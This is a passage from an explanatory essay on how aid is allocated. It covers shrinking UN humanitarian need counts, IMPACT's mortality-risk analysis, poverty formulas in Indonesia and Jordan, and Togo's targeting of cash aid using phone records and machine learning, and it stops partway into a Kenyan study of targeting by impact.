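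Planners now use severity grades to narrow down whom to help, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The country's plan for 2026 counted 14.9 million people in need, targeted 7.3 million in areas at severity 3 and 4, and gave priority to 4.7 million in areas at severity 4. The framework's designers had been wary of such uses, writing that the phases "do not imply prioritization of humanitarian needs" and that nobody should use the results to rank one crisis above another. They had also not yet worked out how to divide a district's people among the phases, so the grade describes the district as a whole. A starving family in a mildly affected district can therefore rank behind a family that is coping in a severely affected one.

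Donors had provided 45% of the money for 2026 by early December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reports that aid organisations had reached 95 million people, while 31 million with severe needs had received nothing. People counted as reached may have received very little aid. In the Central African Republic in 2025, more than half of the people who got any aid received a third of what agencies had planned for them.

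In the 2027 edition, launched on 7 December 2026, OCHA counts 234 million people in need, slightly fewer than a year earlier, and targets 148 million, 13 million more. Its funding request rose by $4 billion to $37 billion. OCHA attributes the increase to growing needs and higher costs, so the slightly lower count is hard to interpret as an improvement.

### Fewer people in need, by definition

Concern Worldwide's percentage implies that the UN counted almost 300 million people in need in mid-2025. Six months later, the figure for 2026 was 239 million. Part of the drop came from stricter rules about whom to count, as OCHA acknowledges in its country reports for West and Central Africa.

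| Country | People in need, 2026 | Change from 2025 | Main change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | 4.0 million | −42% | Counts only the departments hit hardest by shocks, and within them only places at severity 3 or above |
| DR Congo | 14.9 million | −30% | Counts fewer kinds of shock and concentrates on the most severe areas |
| Burkina Faso | 4.4 million | −25% | Counts only areas at severity 3 or above, and uses larger areas |
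| Mali | 5.1 million | −24% | Counts areas at severity 3 or above only if shocks, not chronic poverty, caused the need, plus neighbouring areas that felt the effects |
| Cameroon | 2.9 million | −12% | Counts only areas at severity 3 or above |

OCHA attributes some of the fall in Burkina Faso's count to real progress, for instance on water supply, but says the lower counts in Chad, Congo and Cameroon don't mean the situation has improved. The foreword to *Somalia HNRP 2026*, the UN-coordinated plan for that country, attributes a 20% fall to "a stricter definition of needs rather than improved conditions".

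The new rule can change the count abruptly. It counts only phase 3 and above, so all 60,000 people in the invented district, which is in phase 2, are dropped from the national total. If the nutrition group changed the district's grade from 2 to 3, all 60,000 would be counted again, without any change in how much they had to eat.

There are decent reasons for the stricter rules. Emergency aid exists to deal with shocks. It can't cure a country's long-term poverty, which is the job of its government and development agencies. Plans had also set targets beyond what agencies could deliver. Chad's 2025 plan targeted 5.5 million people, but by the end of the year agencies expected to have reached 2 million. OCHA also cites the Red Cross principle of impartiality, which puts the most urgent cases first. And a common cutoff should make countries' figures easier to compare.

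In practice, the cutoff varies between countries. Mali excluded severe need that had no recent shock behind it. OCHA's *Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan Afghanistan 2026* records that senior aid officials there kept districts at severity 3 even outside the areas hit by shocks, because severe need was so widespread. The Central African Republic considered shocks from the past 24 months instead of 12, because so little aid had arrived in 2025. Each choice is sensible, but the differences make the countries' totals harder to compare.

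The more serious objection is that officials are fitting need to the budget. OCHA's report on Chad says that the change "simply aligns figures with available financial resources and sharper prioritization". But a family's hunger does not depend on how much money donors have available. In Congo, 24.8 million people were at crisis or emergency levels of hunger in late 2025, by the international scale that food agencies use, yet the official number in need of any kind of aid was 14.9 million, which left out about 10 million people in a food crisis.

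The *Collective NGO Statement on Release of the 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* (2025), which 89 charities and networks issued, says that successive rounds of narrowing have "already left millions behind". The signatories accept that agencies must identify who is worst off, but warn that "we have reached the limits" of analysing severity. They also point out that development funding is falling. If so, people left out of the humanitarian count and referred to development agencies may get no help.

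A short budget is a good reason to target fewer people for aid, but not to count fewer people as in need. Chad's plan for 2026 targets 2.9 million people. That is 73% of those in need under the new rules, but only about 41% of the 7 million counted a year earlier. The aid is the same in both cases, but donors can learn much more about the effects of their cuts from the second percentage. OCHA could keep its strict targets and publish the wider count next to them.

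### Ranking threats to life

IMPACT Initiatives, a research organisation in Geneva that surveys people in crises, has tried a narrower approach, looking for places where people are dying in unusual numbers or soon will be. Its *2025 Acute Needs Analysis* (2026) reports on a pilot in 19 crises. The organisation ran the pilot because funding cuts had forced agencies to choose more carefully and had also weakened the surveys they relied on to choose.

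For each area, an analyst fills in a worksheet with any recent data on four systems (food, water, living conditions, and health and nutrition services) and on disease and malnutrition. The worksheet compares the data with emergency thresholds. If at least three of the four systems are failing and people's health is already suffering badly, it flags a possible risk of excess mortality. The usual threshold for excess mortality is more than one death per 10,000 people a day, or twice the normal death rate where that is known.

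The analyst then tests rival explanations, such as that the failures are driving deaths above the threshold, that the situation is severe but deaths will stay below it, or that clinics and food aid are still holding deaths down. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Headquarters reviews the conclusion, which includes a certainty rating.

IMPACT found areas at risk of excess mortality in 8 of the 19 crises, including all of Gaza and large parts of Sudan, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. Looking at several systems together helps identify dangers that an analysis centred on food would probably rank too low. In parts of southern and western South Sudan, for example, the danger seemed to come mainly from bad water, poor living conditions and a lack of health care.

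IMPACT Initiatives acknowledges that the method leaves out a lot. It doesn't cover deaths from violence, which analysts can't forecast well, or needs that are unlikely to kill anyone soon. It works by area, so it can miss a minority in danger in a district that is otherwise coping. It also generally leaves out what the affected communities want most.

IMPACT ran a small test of several versions of the flagging rules, using 2024 survey data from the Central African Republic, where it could compare the flags with actual death rates. It chose a version that raised few false alarms but missed some areas where death rates were already above the emergency threshold. Analysts can correct these misses at the second stage if other evidence is strong enough. Nobody yet knows how well the rules work in other countries.

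Preventing deaths is a defensible basis for deciding where the last consignment of medical supplies goes, but a poor guide to what else people need. IMPACT recommends using its results as only one input. It also planned a separate framework for communities' priorities in 2026. If the two are kept apart, a donor with little money may look only at the list about deaths. They can be combined, as in the Central African Republic, where aid organisations based their priority areas for 2026 partly on places that affected communities had identified.

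### One standard for refugees and everyone else

The UN counts people who flee a war differently if they cross a border. Its refugee agency, UNHCR, coordinates aid for refugees, and its assessments use different methods from those for people displaced inside their own country. The Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organisation, argues in *A common approach to understanding needs across crisis-affected populations* (2025) that these differences make it impossible to tell which group is worse off.

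The council proposes combining the two systems. JIAF would establish where needs are most severe, for refugees and everyone else, and UNHCR's group discussions with displaced people would help decide what kind of aid to provide. JIAF would need extra questions on dangers specific to refugees, such as being forced back to the country they fled. It would also have to become much simpler, because the council considers the present process "untenably heavy". The council hoped to see the full change in the plans for 2027.

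A shared measure is fairer than two that nobody can compare. But the proposal gives affected people much less say in where aid goes than in how it arrives. People in places with few aid workers and little data would also get less aid until someone counted them. The council accepts that crises in these places would "likely get less funding and priority", and hopes that this would encourage agencies to raise money for surveys.

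### Predicting hunger where nobody has asked

The JIAF manual said in 2023 that no model was good enough to do this kind of analysis on its own. AI is now most visible at an earlier stage, in estimating hunger. In January 2020, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) launched HungerMap Live, a public website covering more than 90 countries. It combines data on food, weather, prices, farming and other conditions. Where there were no recent surveys, the first version used machine learning to estimate how many people weren't eating enough. Version 2.0, which came out in April 2026, adds forecasts of where hunger will get worse.

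World Food Programme (WFP) staff in Somalia use AI to choose which communities to help first. In allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), a UN News report, they say it drew their attention to Burhakaba, a district north-west of the capital. WFP then gave food to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who leads the agency's analysis in Somalia, said they knew about the danger before malnutrition drove people from their homes or killed them. But children were already filling the district's clinics when UN News reported on it, so the warning came too late for some.

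One success doesn't show how accurate the forecasts are. To measure that, WFP would have to compare them with later surveys and count both the false alarms and the districts where hunger grew without a warning. *Machine learning can guide food security efforts when primary data are not available* (Martini et al., 2022) tested the kind of models behind the first version. They explained up to 81% of the variation in how many people ate too little. However, some regions are hungrier than others year after year, and a model can score well by learning which ones. It may still miss a sudden rise in hunger, which is when a warning matters most.

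Better forecasts don't increase the amount of food available. Six million Somalis faced crisis levels of hunger in mid-2026, and the World Food Programme could reach about one in ten of those in need. Renk said the tool helps his team set priorities but "doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable".

Analysts preparing for a JIAF meeting read surveys, clinic records and situation reports, and a language model can condense hundreds of pages of this material into a draft summary in minutes. A wrong number in the draft is fairly easy to catch by looking it up. An omission is harder to notice, such as a missing sentence about a minority whose neighbours keep them away from the well. An agency can measure such errors only if its staff still read some of the reports in full.

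All these tools depend on data collection, which the cuts have severely disrupted. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) says gaps in the data prevented a nationwide hunger analysis for Sudan's lean season from June to September 2026. In the months before, about 19.5 million people there had faced crisis levels of hunger or worse. In Congo, which has more than 100 million people, IMPACT could analyse only the east. It notes that fighting and remoteness both endanger people and keep surveyors away, so the places missing from the data are often among the worst off. Model estimates are most tempting in those places, but the lack of data also makes them hardest to check there.

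Missing data can also make a crisis look less severe than it is. In the Central African Republic, recorded cases of gender-based violence fell from 16,177 in the first nine months of 2024 to 10,372 in the same months of 2025. OCHA attributes most of the fall to funding cuts, which had reduced the share of the country with services for survivors from 44% to 20%. In July 2026 the Global Protection Cluster's *Predictive Modeling for JIAF 2.0 Outcome Indicator on HR/IHL Violations* (2026) introduced guidance on using prediction for the part of JIAF that measures violations of human rights and the laws of war. A model trained on case records like these will predict less violence where survivors can no longer report it, unless its builders correct for the closed services.

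## Poverty formulas and neighbours' rankings in Indonesia and Jordan

A United Nations count can show that a district needs help, but someone still has to choose which households there get it. Richer countries usually check people's incomes. In poorer countries, most people who might qualify work informally, selling vegetables or laying bricks for cash, and have no payslips. Governments there often use a poverty formula, which economists call a proxy means test, to estimate a household's living standard from easily observed traits, such as the type of roof. Other governments ask neighbours who is poorest.

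### How a poverty formula works

Statisticians start by surveying a sample of households in detail about what they ate, bought and used. They divide each household's total by the number of people in it to get consumption per person, which is the formula's definition of how well off someone is. Interviewers also record traits that are harder to hide or misremember, such as the type of floor, the number of children and whether there is a television.

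The statisticians then run a regression, which finds the weights that make the traits match the recorded consumption as closely as possible:

predicted consumption = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is a trait (for example, 1 for a household with a television and 0 for one without), each *b* is the weight of that trait, and *a* is a starting figure. A computer calculates the values of *a* and each *b* that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and recorded consumption. Officials then need to collect only the traits from everyone else. Software applies the weights, and the government pays households that score below a threshold, or starts with the lowest score and works upwards until the money runs out.

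A couple in a dry hill village might live with their three children and the husband's mother. If the household consumes $38 per person a month and the threshold is $45, a perfect measure would include them.

| Trait | Weight | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | | $70 |
| Five people besides the head of household, at −$4 each | −$20 | $50 |
| Earth floor | −$8 | $42 |
| Head of household has only primary schooling | −$6 | $36 |
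| Television | +$5 | $41 |
| Vehicle (a 20-year-old pickup) | +$12 | $53 |

The family would qualify at $41 without the pickup, but doesn't qualify with it. The arithmetic is correct, and households with a vehicle in the sample did consume $12 more per person than otherwise similar households. But many of those owners drove newer cars to jobs in town, while this family uses its pickup to fetch water. If the family sold the pickup, it would qualify for aid but would have to pay someone to bring the water.

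A separate weight for old vehicles would help this family, but no list of traits covers every case. The formula is also slow to reflect a loss of income. If the husband breaks a leg and can't work, the family's score doesn't change, because its floor and schooling are the same. Newer data, such as the phone records Togo used, can replace data on floors and televisions, but a model still has to learn its weights from a sample.

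### Three methods in 640 neighbourhoods

Indonesia had good reason to look for a better way to choose who received aid. From 2005 it paid about $10 a month to some 19 million households during economic crises, choosing them using neighbourhood leaders' lists and an asset survey. The World Bank estimated that 47% of the poor got nothing in the first round, while 45% of the money went to people who weren't poor. When the programme returned in 2008, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of protests over the lists.

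*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment, run with the Indonesian government, that compared three ways of choosing which households would get a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3 or a little more than a day's wage. It covered 640 neighbourhoods in North Sumatra, South Sulawesi and Central Java. The neighbourhoods had 54 households on average, and about 30% were urban. An independent firm first surveyed the consumption of 5,756 households without mentioning any programme. The researchers then randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of the three methods. The government fixed the number of payments in advance, enough for about 30% of households.

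- **Formula (209 neighbourhoods):** officials went door to door and recorded 49 indicators, which they weighted separately for each district. On average, the indicators accounted for 48% of the variation in consumption.
- **Community (214):** residents ranked everyone at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest and the other for the most well-off. He took cards with households' names in random order and asked where each belonged. This took about an hour and 40 minutes.
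- **Hybrid (217):** residents ranked everyone in the same way, but knew that officials would check the result. The officials then applied the formula to the households at the bottom of the ranking, one and a half times as many as there were payments.

The researchers counted exclusion and inclusion errors against a poverty line of about $2 of consumption per person a day, adjusted for local prices.

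| | Formula | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Non-poor households that were paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Poorest half of the poor left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |

Every method missed about half of the poor. A shortage of payments explains little of this, because there were nearly as many payments as poor households. Errors in the consumption survey probably make all three methods look worse than they were. The formula's three-point lead is small, and most of the extra mistakes at the meetings involved households near the poverty line. Alatas and colleagues simulated a monthly payment of 100,000 rupiah and found that it would cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with the meetings. The difference between the two results could be due to chance.

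The design put the formula at a disadvantage. A community ranking orders the households in one neighbourhood but can't show whether its poorest family is poorer than the poorest family a mile away. The formula can make that comparison, but the fixed quotas kept it from using the result. If it could have shifted payments between neighbourhoods, its lead over the community methods would have been about six points.

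Residents strongly preferred the meetings. Staff posted the lists publicly with a comment box beside them, and the boxes collected an average of 1.7 complaints in neighbourhoods that used the formula and 0.6 in those that used meetings. About 94% of neighbourhood heads thought the meetings were an appropriate method, compared with 57% for the formula. Meetings cost $65 per neighbourhood, compared with $146 for the formula, and were still cheaper after including the value of residents' time.

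### Favouritism, fatigue or a different idea of poverty

The usual objection to letting communities choose is elite capture, in which local leaders steer aid to their friends and relatives. The researchers tested for this by opening half of the meetings to everyone and restricting the other half to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. The restricted meetings made no more mistakes than the open ones. Leaders might have dominated the open meetings too, so the researchers also checked who got the money. In the open meetings, leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to be chosen than under the formula.

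That is good evidence for these neighbourhoods and this payment, but $3 gives a leader little reason to risk a quarrel with the neighbours. A monthly payment that lasts for years would be more tempting. The researchers accept that people might learn to manipulate the process over time.

Tiredness may explain some of the mistakes. The first household on the string was about six percentage points less likely to be misplaced than the last, although that gap could be due to chance.

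Alatas and colleagues concluded that the main reason was residents' different idea of poverty. To support this, they had to show that residents weren't simply bad at guessing their neighbours' consumption. In the first survey, each household had privately ranked the others in the sample and placed itself on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The researchers compared these answers with the final rankings using correlations, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

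| Ranking compared with | Formula | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |

So the meetings came closer to what Bradshaw called felt need. But neighbours and the household itself could still all misjudge how poor it was, for example because its house was tidy. The researchers therefore looked at households that the formula would score alike. Neighbours still tended to rank the ones that consumed less as poorer, so they knew something about consumption that the formula had missed. Their rankings also reflected most of what the formula did measure. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

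Among households with the same measured consumption per person, residents at the meetings ranked widows' households about 11 percentage points poorer than others, and households with ties to local leaders about 5 points richer. They also treated large families as better off than their consumption per person suggested, presumably because people who live together share costs. In the private rankings, illness, disability and a lack of schooling also made a household count as poorer. Random mistakes wouldn't produce this pattern. Residents seem to have considered how well a family could earn or cope with bad luck, as well as what it was consuming at the time.

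The researchers can't fully prove this. Schooling, for instance, might just be a visible sign of poverty that neighbours give too much weight. But people widely agreed on what poverty meant. Daytime meetings drew more women than evening ones and produced similar lists. Ethnic minorities didn't appear to lose out either, as the meetings ranked them slightly poorer than other households with the same consumption.

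The comparison of 30% with 33% therefore partly measures how well residents applied a definition they hadn't chosen. Whether a widow is needier than a married couple who eat the same meals can't be settled with a consumption survey. Alatas and colleagues saw no strong case for overruling the communities, because doing so would have improved accuracy only slightly and people trusted the communities' rankings much more. They rejected the hybrid, which was no more accurate than the meetings and much less popular with residents.

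### Jordan's 57 indicators

Jordan's National Aid Fund launched a cash programme called Takaful in 2019, with World Bank support, and now calls it the Unified Cash Transfer. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the fund chose recipients. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Applicants filled in a form, and a national registry added records from 37 government agencies. The fund first removed households that failed a basic eligibility rule, such as those whose head worked in the public sector or whose income was above the poverty line. It then ranked the rest with a formula of 57 indicators and paid from the poorest upwards until the places ran out. Everyone else received a message that they were "not among the poorest".

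Owning a car less than five years old, or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars ($4,231), ruled a family out automatically. The other indicators only moved it up or down the ranking. An older car and high electricity or water use counted against an applicant, while chronic illness, more children or a woman at the head of the household counted in their favour. The fund refused to publish the full list or the weights, which it said were for internal use and "constantly changing". Jordanian applicants therefore can't look up which indicator lost them the money, as the invented family with the pickup could.

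In Burbaita, a village in one of the poorest parts of southern Jordan, residents use old cars to fetch water from the valley. "The car destroyed us," said a woman whose family lost its payments in 2022. She was guessing at the reason, as most refused applicants had to. A local activist registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his own name so that they could apply for aid and still fetch water. This is understandable, but it makes the formula less accurate because the registry no longer shows who has a car.

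Electricity use is a doubtful sign of wealth for a similar reason. A poor family may use more power because its flat has no insulation and its refrigerator is old.

Some of the problems came from whom the formula counted, not from its weights. It included only the Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women generally can't pass their citizenship on to children they have with a foreign husband. A woman with a Syrian husband and three children therefore counted as a household of one. Better data would not correct this, because the state had decided to leave out the needs of the other four people.

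The form also limited how far a family's declared expenses could exceed its income. The fund said the margin was about 20% and that it had introduced the limit because many applicants claimed high expenses and no income. The suspicion was reasonable, but a family that borrows money to eat looks the same on the form as one that is lying. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had raised the income or lowered the expenses they declared to get the form accepted. Those who declared more income may have hurt their chances, since the formula used the declared income whenever it was higher than its own estimate.

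The organisation interviewed a non-random sample of 36 Takaful applicants, so its findings can't show how often the formula wrongly refused people. The rules the fund confirmed are much firmer evidence.

The fund replied that no indicator apart from the two automatic exclusions could disqualify a family by itself, and that about a quarter of recipients owned cars. The World Bank called the programme "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective" in Jordan. *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (World Bank, 2024) later described it as "a shining example". A programme can be cost-effective and still refuse many families who are poor by its own standard. The fund would need to publish its error rates, as Human Rights Watch asked it to, to show whether this happens in Jordan.

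The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees to run the whole programme. In a survey two years earlier, 67% of applicants didn't know that the fund had a helpline. The fund had also used the formula to set the size of each payment, but stopped after people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing.

### More money, the same formula

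Jordan has since expanded its cash aid, adding 15,000 households in 2024 and another 15,000 in 2025, according to Saraya News' *من 40 إلى 136 دينارا .. المعونة الوطنية توضح قيمة الدعم النقدي للأسر*. By the end of August 2026, the fund was paying 248,282 households across its monthly programmes. The Unified Cash Transfer now pays 40 dinars a month for one person and 15 for each additional person, up to 100 dinars, with another 36 for circumstances such as old age or disability. The fund's director, Khitam Shneikat, said that its budget of 285 million dinars was enough to meet every application.

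The formula still has 57 indicators, as Shneikat told members of parliament in November 2026. Khaberni's *250 ألف أسرة أردنية تتلقى معونات شهرية من صندوق المعونة الوطنية* (2026) reports that the fund updates its data every month from more than 40 agencies and has a waiting list of no more than 2,000 households. Staff visit applicants at home and find about a third of those they visit eligible. The fund removes 1,500 to 1,700 households from its lists each month, according to Khaberni's *الاردن .. المعونة الوطنية* (2026). Applicants can now object online to any item in their file. The call centre has 14 staff for about 2,000 calls a day at the busiest time of the month, or more than 140 each.

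A short waiting list shows that the fund can pay the households it accepts, but not how many poor households the formula excludes or how many never apply. In 2022 the government found about 580,000 households below the poverty line, according to Human Rights Watch's *Jordan should take social protection all way* (2023). At the time, the fund could explain most refusals by the shortage of places. If its budget now covers every eligible applicant, it has to defend the formula and the threshold instead.

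The World Bank is still paying for changes to the system. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reports that the bank had released $111 million of a planned $400 million, and that Jordan expected to launch a new social registry by June 2026, about six months late.

Morocco plans to rely less on this kind of score. Its 2027 finance bill would gradually make households' actual disposable income, based on what they declare, the main test for direct aid, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le ciblage de l'aide sociale basculera vers le revenu disponible* (2026). In November the minister Fouzi Lekjaa told parliament about the current score's limits, as Le Matin's *Aide sociale directe* (2026) reports. An income test would be fairer to the family with the pickup. But officials can't easily check what a street vendor earns, which is the problem poverty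 formulas were invented to avoid.

### Paying everyone in a category

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to pay benefits to all children, all old people and everyone with a disability instead of ranking households. *Non-contributory social transfer programs in developing countries*, which classifies ways of choosing recipients, calls such benefits "in effect universal" when a government applies no further test. A parent would typically need only a birth certificate to claim for a child, and applicants would have no reason to hide a car. Development Pathways, a consultancy, estimated that a modest package for Jordan would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, or less than 1% of national income, rising to slightly more than 2% by 2035. The first-year cost is close to the National Aid Fund's total budget for 2026.

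The main reply is that the same money would be spread over many more people. The fund spends about 21 million dinars a month on 1.15 million people, or roughly 18 dinars each. Divided among all of Jordan's 11 million residents, that would be less than 2 dinars each. Paying only certain categories of people would leave more for each recipient, but bankers' children would still get as much as day labourers' children. The World Bank supports universal protection as a goal but argues that, in the meantime, targeting the poor is one of the most cost-effective ways to use a limited budget.

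The Indonesian results support part of this argument. Poor households made up about 35% of the sample and, judging by the experiment's error rates, received nearly 60% of the formula's payments. Equal shares would have given them only 35%, but would have reached every poor household, while the formula gave nothing to about half of them. A government therefore has a reason to use the formula if it wants to move as much money as possible to the poor as a group, and a reason to avoid it if it thinks no poor family should be left with nothing.

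The International Labour Organization and others reject the idea that the budget is fixed, because governments can raise taxes or move money from elsewhere. They are right about a parliament, which sets its own budget and shouldn't treat it as fixed, but not about the director of an aid fund, who can't raise taxes.

Allocating aid by category, such as age or region, can also miss people in need. A child benefit doesn't help a childless man of 45 who can't find work, and a programme that covers a whole region may help its richer residents most. *South Asia's unprotected poor*, a systematic review, describes an Indian scheme that paid women to give birth in health facilities, in states where few did so. Maternal deaths fell four times as much among the richest fifth as among the poorest fifth.

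Human Rights Watch suggests that countries with little money start by covering all children below a certain age and raise the limit over time. If the limit were three, a poor family whose youngest child is four would still get nothing at first, but it would know that the child's age was the reason.

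## Cash aid by phone record in Togo

A poverty formula only works if someone has recorded each household's flooring, schooling and belongings. Nobody had done this in Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, when Covid-19 arrived in March 2020. More than half of the population is below the international poverty line, but the country had no registry of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, contained nothing about wealth. Lockdowns had put many people out of work, and sending interviewers door to door risked spreading the virus.

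Togo's government had a voter list from late 2019 that gave people's home areas and occupations. On 8 April 2020 it launched Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language), which offered cash to informal workers around the capital, Lomé. They could use their voter number to register from any basic phone, and they received the money through a phone account. Women got about $22.50 a month and men about $20, for three months. In this phase, the government counted people as in need if the lockdown had probably stopped their work, and it paid roughly 510,000 people.

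That November the government extended Novissi to the countryside with GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. The programme now defined need as long-term poverty and used phone records to look for it.

### Choosing the places and the people

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues designed and then evaluated the method, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). The government wanted the money to go to the poorest phone users in the poorest areas. It chose 100 of the country's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units, to reach the poorest villages without concentrating too much of the aid in a few regions.

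To rank the cantons, the researchers took published wealth estimates for every 2.4-kilometre square of Togo. These came from software trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries to recognise signs of wealth in satellite images. Choosing people within the cantons took four more steps:

1. Togo's statistics institute had interviewed 6,171 households in 2018 and 2019 about what they consumed. The researchers used the answers to build a poverty formula with 12 traits.
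2. In September 2020 the institute surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in the target areas. Asking about consumption by phone wasn't feasible, so interviewers asked about belongings and family, and the formula turned the answers into an estimated living standard.
3. The researchers matched each respondent to their phone records, which show who called whom, when, for how long and through which cell tower, along with texts, data use and mobile payments. They reduced these to about 1,000 measures, such as the number of contacts or the share of calls made in each district. Software then worked out which combinations best predicted the formula's estimate.
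4. They applied the resulting model to every subscriber on the network, and the programme paid the registered people with the lowest scores.

The budget could cover 29% of the people who registered in the 100 cantons, which set the threshold at an estimated living standard of about $1.18 a day. The researchers chose the measure of poverty, and the score didn't use what people said they needed.

The score was also a prediction of the formula's result, which was itself a prediction of consumption. The formula accounted for 48% of the variation in consumption across the country. A version built only for rural households accounted for 17% of the variation among them, so even a phone model that matched the formula perfectly could be a poor guide to who in a village was consuming least.

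### Half of the poorest missed

Aiken and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing 29% of people and counted how many of the poorest 29% each one left out. For the 100 cantons, they used the phone survey and treated the formula's estimate as the true measure of poverty. For a hypothetical national programme, they used measured consumption from the 4,171 households in the older survey that they could match to phone records.

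| Method | Poorest left out, 100 cantons | Poorest left out, whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
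| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Poverty formula with a full registry | not tested | 37% |

Phone records reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the area-based methods the government was considering, but increased them by 9% to 35% compared with three methods that need a full registry. These percentages are relative changes. In the actual programme, the gain over choosing by area was 8 to 14 percentage points, which is worthwhile when the alternative is to pay everyone in one district and no one in the next.

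The farm-worker row shows that paying farm workers first would have done nearly as well as using phone records in the 100 cantons and slightly better nationwide. The government could have applied this rule with the voter list, and any villager could have understood it. The government did not consider this option at the time.

### People without a usable record

In the older survey, 71% of rural men owned a phone, but 33% of rural women did. The researchers found that their method didn't systematically rank women worse than men, but they tested only households with phone records. Households that gave no phone number lived on $1.75 a day per adult, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. Leaving out the households without a number also makes the phone method look better compared with a registry, because a registry's interviewers could have visited them.

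Sharing a phone caused a subtler problem. Several people could register from one handset if each had a voter number and their own SIM card, the chip that carries a phone number. But the model based each score on the SIM's history. A woman who normally made calls on her husband's phone and bought a SIM to apply would have no history on her new number, so the model couldn't score her. Up to 27% of registrations in the first two months came from SIMs without usable records, and Aiken and colleagues suspect that many were new or seldom used.

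About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register for the aid, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. These early figures probably understate how many people eventually applied, because registration stayed open until August 2021, and *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) counts 485,977 registered SIMs by then.

A refused applicant would also have struggled to find out why. In Jordan the aid fund could publish its 57 indicators, and a family could then dispute how its car was counted. A phone score combines hundreds of measures through many small decision rules, and even a helpful official couldn't have turned that into a reason the applicant could check. The model also had no way to take into account that an applicant's grain store was empty.

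The designers defend the method by saying they had to act quickly and had no registry. They trained the model on a survey that took two weeks, and payments started within about two months. They present phone data as a supplement to poverty formulas and community rankings that is most useful in a crisis. People without phones couldn't have received the money under any selection rule, because Novissi paid only by phone. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* reports that 138,500 people enrolled through this method.

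People who had lost their income could not reasonably be asked to wait, so the defence is convincing for the autumn of 2020. It is less convincing for the decision to offer no other way into the programme. Village leaders could have nominated people without phones for a small reserve of cash payments, though that would have required some personal contact. The defence also weakens with time, and Togo planned to start building a social registry in 2022.

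### What later programmes found

A randomised evaluation by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) found that the cash improved recipients' food security and mental health, but the researchers couldn't detect those gains from phone records. A model that misses these improvements may well also miss people becoming worse off, which is the most important change to detect in an emergency programme.

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared Togo, Malawi, Côte d'Ivoire and Afghanistan and found the same weakness. The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth ranged from 0.20 in one rural Afghan province to 0.59 in Togo. For food security the correlation never exceeded 0.17, and for income it was close to zero. Predictions were also less accurate within rural areas than across a whole country, because some of a national model's accuracy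 comes from distinguishing urban from rural residents.

The method also becomes less accurate over time. In Togo, if the model and phone records had been about 18 months out of date, the share of the poorest people it identified would have fallen by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly all of its advantage over choosing by area. People also change numbers, and 21% of those in the 2020 survey hadn't been on the network in 2019. Poverty formulas also become outdated, but an agency that relies on phone records has to keep paying for new surveys or lose that advantage.

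The hardest test came in Bangladesh in 2023, where GiveDirectly gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to find the poorest 21% there, using detailed consumption surveys of 5,006 households. A poverty formula found 52% of them, phone records 32% and neighbours' meetings 26%, while a lottery would have found 21%. The formula was a best case because it had just been built from local data. As in Indonesia, neighbours were more likely to choose widowed people.

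The low cost of phone records is still a large advantage when a programme has little money and many households to screen, because interviews can use up much of the budget. The researchers estimate that phone-based selection would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, after allowing for its mistakes. J-PAL reports that programmes in Malawi and the Democratic Republic of Congo have adapted it too. The World Bank describes it as "a complement, not a replacement".

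### Whether the poorest should come first

In all these comparisons, the list with the most poor people on it counts as the best, but the poorest people may not be the ones money helps most.

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) tested this with a GiveDirectly programme in western Kenya. The charity offered about $1,000, or three-quarters of a typical household's yearly spending, to every household with a thatched roof in villages chosen at random from 653. Interviewers returned 9 to 31 months after the payments were due to start. Because other villages got nothing, the researchers could estimate how each type of household would have lived without the money and how much difference the money made.

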